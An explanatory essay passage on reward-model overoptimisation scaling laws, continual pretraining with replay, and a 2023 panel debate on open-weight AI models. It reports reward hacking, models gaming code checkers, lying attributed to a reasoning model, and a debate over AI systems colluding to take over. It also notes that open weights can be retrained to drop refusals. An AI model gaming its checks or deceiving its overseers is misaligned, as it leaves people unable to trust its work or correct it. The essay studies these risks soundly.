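Leo Gao's 20-minute talk in New Orleans shared its title with a paper he had published in October, which gives one part of alignment a score of this kind. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a language model, or filter its answers, to score well on it. On an undated Future of Life Institute page titled *David Krueger*, Krueger calls reward modelling one of the most promising approaches in the short term. But a reward model only approximates human judgement. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, suggests that optimising hard enough for the reward model's score will eventually make the answers worse.

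In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure when this happens. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results against the gold model.

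They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To compare different amounts of optimisation, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it follows directly from n:

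KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R fitted these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it.

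For best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope of R is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. The KL divergence there is 4, and solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

| Answers generated (n) | KL | d | True reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

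Choosing among 22,000 answers gives no better result than choosing among six, and choosing among 24 million gives no benefit at all. But the proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy would think the answers were steadily improving.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to up to 60,000. The last row of the table lies well beyond that range. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, but it can't hold for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

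Individual results were noisier than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers, and the gold model scored it 0.48. From 100 answers, the proxy picked a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, although most people would prefer the sponge. The gold model also makes mistakes, and the experiment treats its scores as the truth.

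### Why larger reward models help

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. With best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's size. With reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell. If α stays at 1 in the example, for simplicity, and β halves to 0.125, the best achievable reward doubles to 2 and the peak moves from about 150 answers to about 24 million. Developers could use such trends to estimate how far they can safely optimize against a given reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

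The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers had expected. A model with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it gave better answers to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence, but it complicates Caballero's view of alignment as inverse scaling, because here the harm came from more optimisation, and a larger reward model reduced it.

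Gao and his colleagues suggested two mechanisms. If a proxy score is the true quality plus random noise, picking the highest scores favors answers whose scores were raised by noise. When quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, each extra point of proxy score brings on average only half a point of quality. This makes progress slower than it looks, but it can't make quality fall. To explain the fall, they pointed to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

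A possible remedy for that second mechanism is to collect fresh judgements as the language model changes and train a new reward model on them. If optimisation runs in k equal stages with a new reward model for each, the reinforcement-learning formula gives an extra reward of βd log k. This assumes that the constants stay the same across stages and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers had tested.

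They also said their law doesn't cover a model that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Their own models weren't capable enough to do this, and they warned that the trends might break down with models that were. Sharp breaks of the kind Caballero's formula can't predict would be most dangerous in this case.

### After 2022

Many developers now use direct alignment methods, which train the language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, as judged by GPT-4. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of his best-of-n formula, did about as well. The results therefore support over-optimisation in general more than either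 exact formula.

Since then, much of the concern has moved to reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's work, for example by running tests on its code. A checker is also a proxy, and a model can learn to satisfy it without doing the task. Dalrymple blames this kind of training for what he calls pathological lying by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. He is still fairly optimistic and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, because he thinks models start out slightly good after learning from human writing and get better when trained on written principles. Learning to game checkers has the opposite effect, so his forecast depends on which effect is stronger.

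Researchers still disagree about how far such behaviour extrapolates. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, the host and Greenblatt, a safety researcher, debated whether the reward hacking behind an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, would carry over to superintelligent systems that team up to take over the world. Gao's law can't settle this, because it describes models too weak to plan against their overseers.

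### Whether researchers agreed

Trazzi gave the last talk of the December 2022 workshop, a ten-minute talk titled "Are AI Researchers Aligned About AGI Alignment?" Other evidence from that year suggests that they weren't. Grace's survey went to half the authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, and about 15% replied, so people with strong views may have been overrepresented. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI* reports on interviews held in February and March 2022 with 97 researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, so many of them hadn't yet settled their opinions on the subject. Specialists also find it hard to say where their own field stands. The organisers of *Community polls on alignment controversies II* set up their polls because people they talked to had very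 different impressions of it.

A half-hour panel followed Trazzi's talk. Krueger, Kaplan and Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist who studies neural networks, joined remotely. Caballero sat with Joel Hestness of Cerebras, Jonas Andrulis of the German AI company Aleph Alpha and Jenia Jitsev of LAION. Krueger wanted people to be able to refuse a path, while Caballero thought competition would determine which path they took.

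Rish took a position between these two. In her December 2023 talk, *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, she said that researchers should work on safety and capabilities together and that neither had to come at the other's expense. She called herself "more like a techno-optimist" and concluded in favour of "caution without fear". She took her model of the future from "The Gentle Seduction", a story by Marc Stiegler in which some civilisations fail because they rush ahead and others because they are too afraid.

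She also thought that current networks were much less capable of acting on their own than brains, because a brain is always active and a transformer isn't, though she called this "just an opinion". This argument is less reassuring now, because developers can keep a model active with a simple program that calls it repeatedly, which is how AI agents work. Krueger, speaking at the same event, already expected people to plug AI into everything, in combinations that nobody fully understood. He said humanity might have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time and should start preparing.

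## Open models and the December 2023 panel

Few researchers outside the large companies could test ideas about scaling or safety on the largest models, because they didn't have the computers. In her slides, Rish quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI saying that "the most benefits will go to whoever has the biggest computer". She calls the difference in computing power between companies and universities a "compute gap" and says it is widening. According to the abstract of a 2023 talk at the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, this is why Mila and several non-profit groups joined forces. They wanted to keep the most advanced AI from becoming concentrated in a few large companies.

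### From volunteer groups to a supercomputer

Two of those groups, EleutherAI and LAION, each had an hour on the same morning of the second workshop. EleutherAI began as an online collective that wanted to reproduce GPT-3. LAION, a German non-profit, compiles huge collections of captioned images. In June 2022, the last morning at Saint-Sauveur included 50 minutes of updates on a collaboration between Mila, LAION, EleutherAI and Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion two months later.

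In the same month, Rish's group wrote a proposal to INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme that gives scientists time on government supercomputers. Stella Biderman announced in *INCITE 2023 Award* that the proposal had won 5.94 million hours on the V100 graphics processors (GPUs) of Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. She thanked people at EleutherAI, Mila, LAION, IBM, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and Stability AI. India Education Diary's *Université de Montréal’s Professor bags a big U.S. prize honour* gives the award as 990,000 node-hours, which is the same amount because each node has six GPUs. This is equivalent to about 680 GPUs running continuously for a year.

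*INCITE Project* describes the group's plan to build models that handle many kinds of data and to release them publicly. The first results came in May 2023 with RedPajama-INCITE, two language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which the group built with the company Together and others. CERC-AAI Lab's *Projects* reports that each model was trained on a trillion tokens, and rates the smaller model and a further-tuned version of the larger one as the best of their sizes on release. Other teams used the grant for Robin, a family of models that answer questions about images, and Lag-Llama, which forecasts time series such as electricity demand.

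The grant narrowed the compute gap, but a large gap remained. The largest models in the group's main study had 9.6 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had reached 175 billion three years earlier.

### Updating a model without starting again

In that study, Kshitij Gupta, Benjamin Thérien, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a way to reduce the computing power needed for training. When new text becomes available, developers often train a new model from scratch on the old and new text together. If a developer collects the same amount of text each year, this means training on one batch in the first year, two in the second and so on, or 15 batches over five years. Continuing each time from the previous year's model would mean training on only five. The researchers wanted to know whether this second method, continual pretraining, could produce an equally good model.

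The difficulty is learning new things without losing old ones, an ability the organisers included in their definition of AGI. Once training no longer includes the old text, nothing corrects the model as it overwrites what it learned from that text.

How fast this happens depends on the learning rate. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start of training, which they call warming up, and then lower it along a cosine curve:

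η(s) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πs)

Here s is the share of the decay completed, from 0 to 1. In the group's standard setting, the rate η fell from 3 × 10^−4 to 3 × 10^−5. By the end of training, the model therefore takes small steps, so it forgets slowly but also learns slowly. Re-warming means raising the rate again when the new text arrives, then lowering it a second time.

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues tested this in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), using the 410-million-parameter version of EleutherAI's Pythia. The model had been trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English text collection, and they continued its training on 297 billion tokens of a newer collection, SlimPajama. With a constant learning rate, the model did best on the new text for the first 100 billion tokens, but by 200 billion it had fallen behind a model trained on SlimPajama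 alone. The re-warmed models finished ahead of both. With a higher peak rate, they learned more of the new text and forgot more of the old, while the length of the warm-up hardly mattered.

Re-warming the learning rate raised the loss even when the training data stayed the same. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, measured this by continuing to train a model on the Pile, the dataset it had already been trained on. The loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 before falling. When they switched to SlimPajama with the same learning rates, the loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.35. Re-warming may thus account for somewhat under a third of the initial forgetting, although the effects of re-warming and changing datasets need not simply add up.

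To limit forgetting, the researchers mixed some of the old text, which was always the Pile, into the new. This technique is called replay. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so every replayed token displaced a new one. With 25% replay in a run of 200 billion tokens, for example, the model saw 150 billion tokens of German and 50 billion from the Pile. They compared the results with full retraining on both collections. Lower losses are better.

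| Model size and new text | Training | Loss on old text | Loss on new text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million, newer English | New text only | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Full retraining | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405 million, German | New text only | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | Full retraining | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 9.6 billion, newer English | New text only | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
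| | 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | Full retraining | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Switching to German did the most harm. Before the switch, the small model's loss on the Pile was 2.17, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 11%. Training on German alone raised the loss to 3.56, or a probability of about 3%. Even 1% replay reduced the loss to 2.83, and 25% replay brought the probability back to about 10%. With enough replay, the updated model matched full retraining on average while using 200 billion tokens of training instead of 500 billion. For the newer English text, its loss came within 0.02 of full retraining with half the training. These savings apply only if the first model already exists.

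The updated models were slightly better than the retrained ones on new text and slightly worse on old text. At 9.6 billion parameters, their average benchmark scores were almost equal, at 47.7% and 48.0%. But the updated model did much worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. It scored 28.8%, while the retrained model scored 37.8%. Ibrahim and his colleagues suspected that they had used too little training data, and pointed to a later model from another team whose MMLU score improved with the same techniques. They also ran each experiment only once and mostly studied a single update, so the fivefold repetition in the example above is an extrapolation.

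They proposed a way to avoid re-warming. The developer lowers the learning rate to a moderate value and holds it there indefinitely. To produce a finished model, the developer copies the current one and lowers the rate further only for the copy. The next update continues from the original. This worked as well as the cosine curve for a small model trained on three batches of similar text, but they didn't test it on a change of language. The Chinese company DeepSeek also started from a checkpoint whose rate had not yet fallen when it continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens, with 30% replay, to improve its programming.

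Both techniques need materials that companies often withhold when they publish a model's weights. Replay requires the original training text, and a smooth continuation requires a checkpoint from before the final decay. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a model could generate substitute text for replay when its training data are secret. The Allen Institute for AI, whose OLMo project Dirk Groeneveld presented at the sixth workshop, released its model two months later with the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

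### The panel

The panel "Open-source and the Future of AI: Maximizing Benefits while Reducing Risks" ran for an hour and three-quarters at the sixth workshop, on the afternoon of 15 December 2023. The programme lists twelve panellists. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, joined remotely. The others were Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Percy Liang, Jenia Jitsev, Julia Bossmann, Ethan Caballero, Nora Belrose, Joscha Bach, Quintin Pope and Rish.

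The organisers posted a video and linked to a series of tweets about the discussion. The positions described here are ones panellists took elsewhere, mostly in late 2023, not a record of what they said that afternoon.

Governments were deciding the question at the time. EU negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the AI Act a week earlier, after arguing over exemptions for open models. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, members of the US Congress had asked Meta to explain why it released the weights of its LLaMA model, which they considered dangerous.

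Several panellists had already clashed in public. Marcus's *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* describes a November quarrel on X involving LeCun and Tegmark, partly over regulation. At the end of October, LeCun had told Tegmark on X that Tegmark, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If they succeeded, LeCun wrote, a few companies would control AI.

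Bengio and Tegmark had signed the March 2023 open letter from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter was about training rather than release, but anyone who thinks a model is too dangerous to train has at least as much reason not to publish it. In a 2017 paper, Bostrom had expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but feared that it could later make the race between developers closer and leave the leader less time for safety work.

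Belrose, who led interpretability research at EleutherAI, and Pope were much less worried. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by a more pessimistic critic. If the risk is that low, there is less to gain from restricting open models, and the harm from concentrated power matters more by comparison.

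Liang had co-written the most detailed policy argument, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023), which Stanford HAI published two days before the panel. The brief warned that licensing and liability for downstream harm would disproportionately burden open developers. A group that publishes weights has no control over what others do with them, while a company that sells access to a model can monitor its customers. In some cases, the brief recommended intervening further downstream, such as at the point where someone tries to use a model's output to do harm.

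### What the two sides argued

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) lists external oversight, faster progress and decentralised control as the advantages of openness. The Summit work is a fair example of the first two. Gupta's team could study forgetting because EleutherAI had published a model, its data and its training software; access through a chat window would not have been enough. Other developers could then use the results.

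But oversight doesn't always require publishing a model's weights. A company can give selected researchers deep access to the model and withhold the weights from everyone else. The abstract of Software Freedom Conservancy's *Balancing Innovation and Safety*, a 2024 talk, recommends exploring such alternatives for certain future models whose dangers may outweigh the benefits of openness, at least at first. The weakness is that the company chooses the researchers and may leave out its harshest critics.

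The argument about power is more fundamental. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if the law keeps powerful models closed, determined people can still train their own or obtain existing ones through bribery, blackmail or theft. Only the very rich and the unscrupulous would then have access, and they could become more powerful than any state.

This argument is persuasive about the danger of a monopoly but less so about the remedy. Stealing a well-guarded model is much harder than downloading one, so keeping models closed can reduce the number of dangerous users, though not eliminate them. Published weights also don't distribute power equally. Running a large model for millions of tasks takes a great many chips, so by Brockman's reasoning, whoever has the biggest computer still gains most. Openness is valuable because it gives everyone else a usable model and some independence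 from its maker, but it doesn't close the compute gap. To address that gap, LAION petitioned in March 2023 for a publicly funded international supercomputer modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The first argument against releasing a model's weights is that people can misuse them. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to drop its refusals as easily as to learn German. At a 2025 event, Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI noted that open models lack the enforceable terms of service that closed ones have, according to MoFo's *SXSW Retrospective*. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can block users or withdraw the model, but it can't do either with an open model once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

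Liang and his co-authors answered that the important quantity is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or existing technology. A model adds little risk if it repeats instructions that a search engine can already find. They considered the evidence of marginal risk quite limited. Mike Linksvayer of GitHub argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Risks of Open Source AI Also Exist in Closed Systems* that closed AI may be the bigger risk because so many more people use it.

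Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but it is an awkward basis for an irreversible decision. Limited evidence of harm from the models of 2023 is little help in judging those of 2026, and a study that finds a new danger after release comes too late. If the baseline for each release is the open models already available, each may add little risk while the series adds a lot. Linksvayer's point about numbers also leaves out control, since the owner of a popular closed service can still change it for all its users at once.

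### Open models since 2023

Policymakers adopted much of Liang's framework. In CSIS's *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy*, a US official worried about misuse and accountability but stressed the need to measure marginal risks and benefits. In July 2024, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring them. In August 2025, the Scaling Laws podcast episode *The Open Questions Surrounding Open Source AI* described a "swift" pivot to open source after the initial concerns.

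By the eighth workshop, in December 2025, competition between countries had become a large part of the debate. The schedule included a talk on Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a panel on AI as a "geopolitical advantage", according to *8th Neural Scaling Workshop @ NeurIPS*. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest closed models by some months. Researchers now have far better models to study than the organisers could offer in 2023, but these come mainly from large companies rather than alliances of universities and volunteers.

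A lag of months also makes the argument about misuse more urgent. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Such safeguards depend on controlling access, so if open models reach the same abilities soon afterwards, the restrictions on closed models mostly give people time to prepare. A witness in the Canadian parliament, quoted on openparliament.ca, asked whether models that could help someone create an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon should be open.

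Several panellists have continued to support openness. LeCun still argued that it speeds up progress, improves safety through transparency and prevents a dangerous concentration of power, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. Liang and his co-authors published a peer-reviewed version of their brief, and a start-up that Rish co-founded had released compressed open models by 2025. Bengio's best-known change of mind was about how soon AI could become dangerous, and it came in early 2023, before the panel. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* reports that he later joined Yejin Choi, Eric Xing and Yuval Noah Harari for a discussion at Davos, where the speakers again disagreed about open source.
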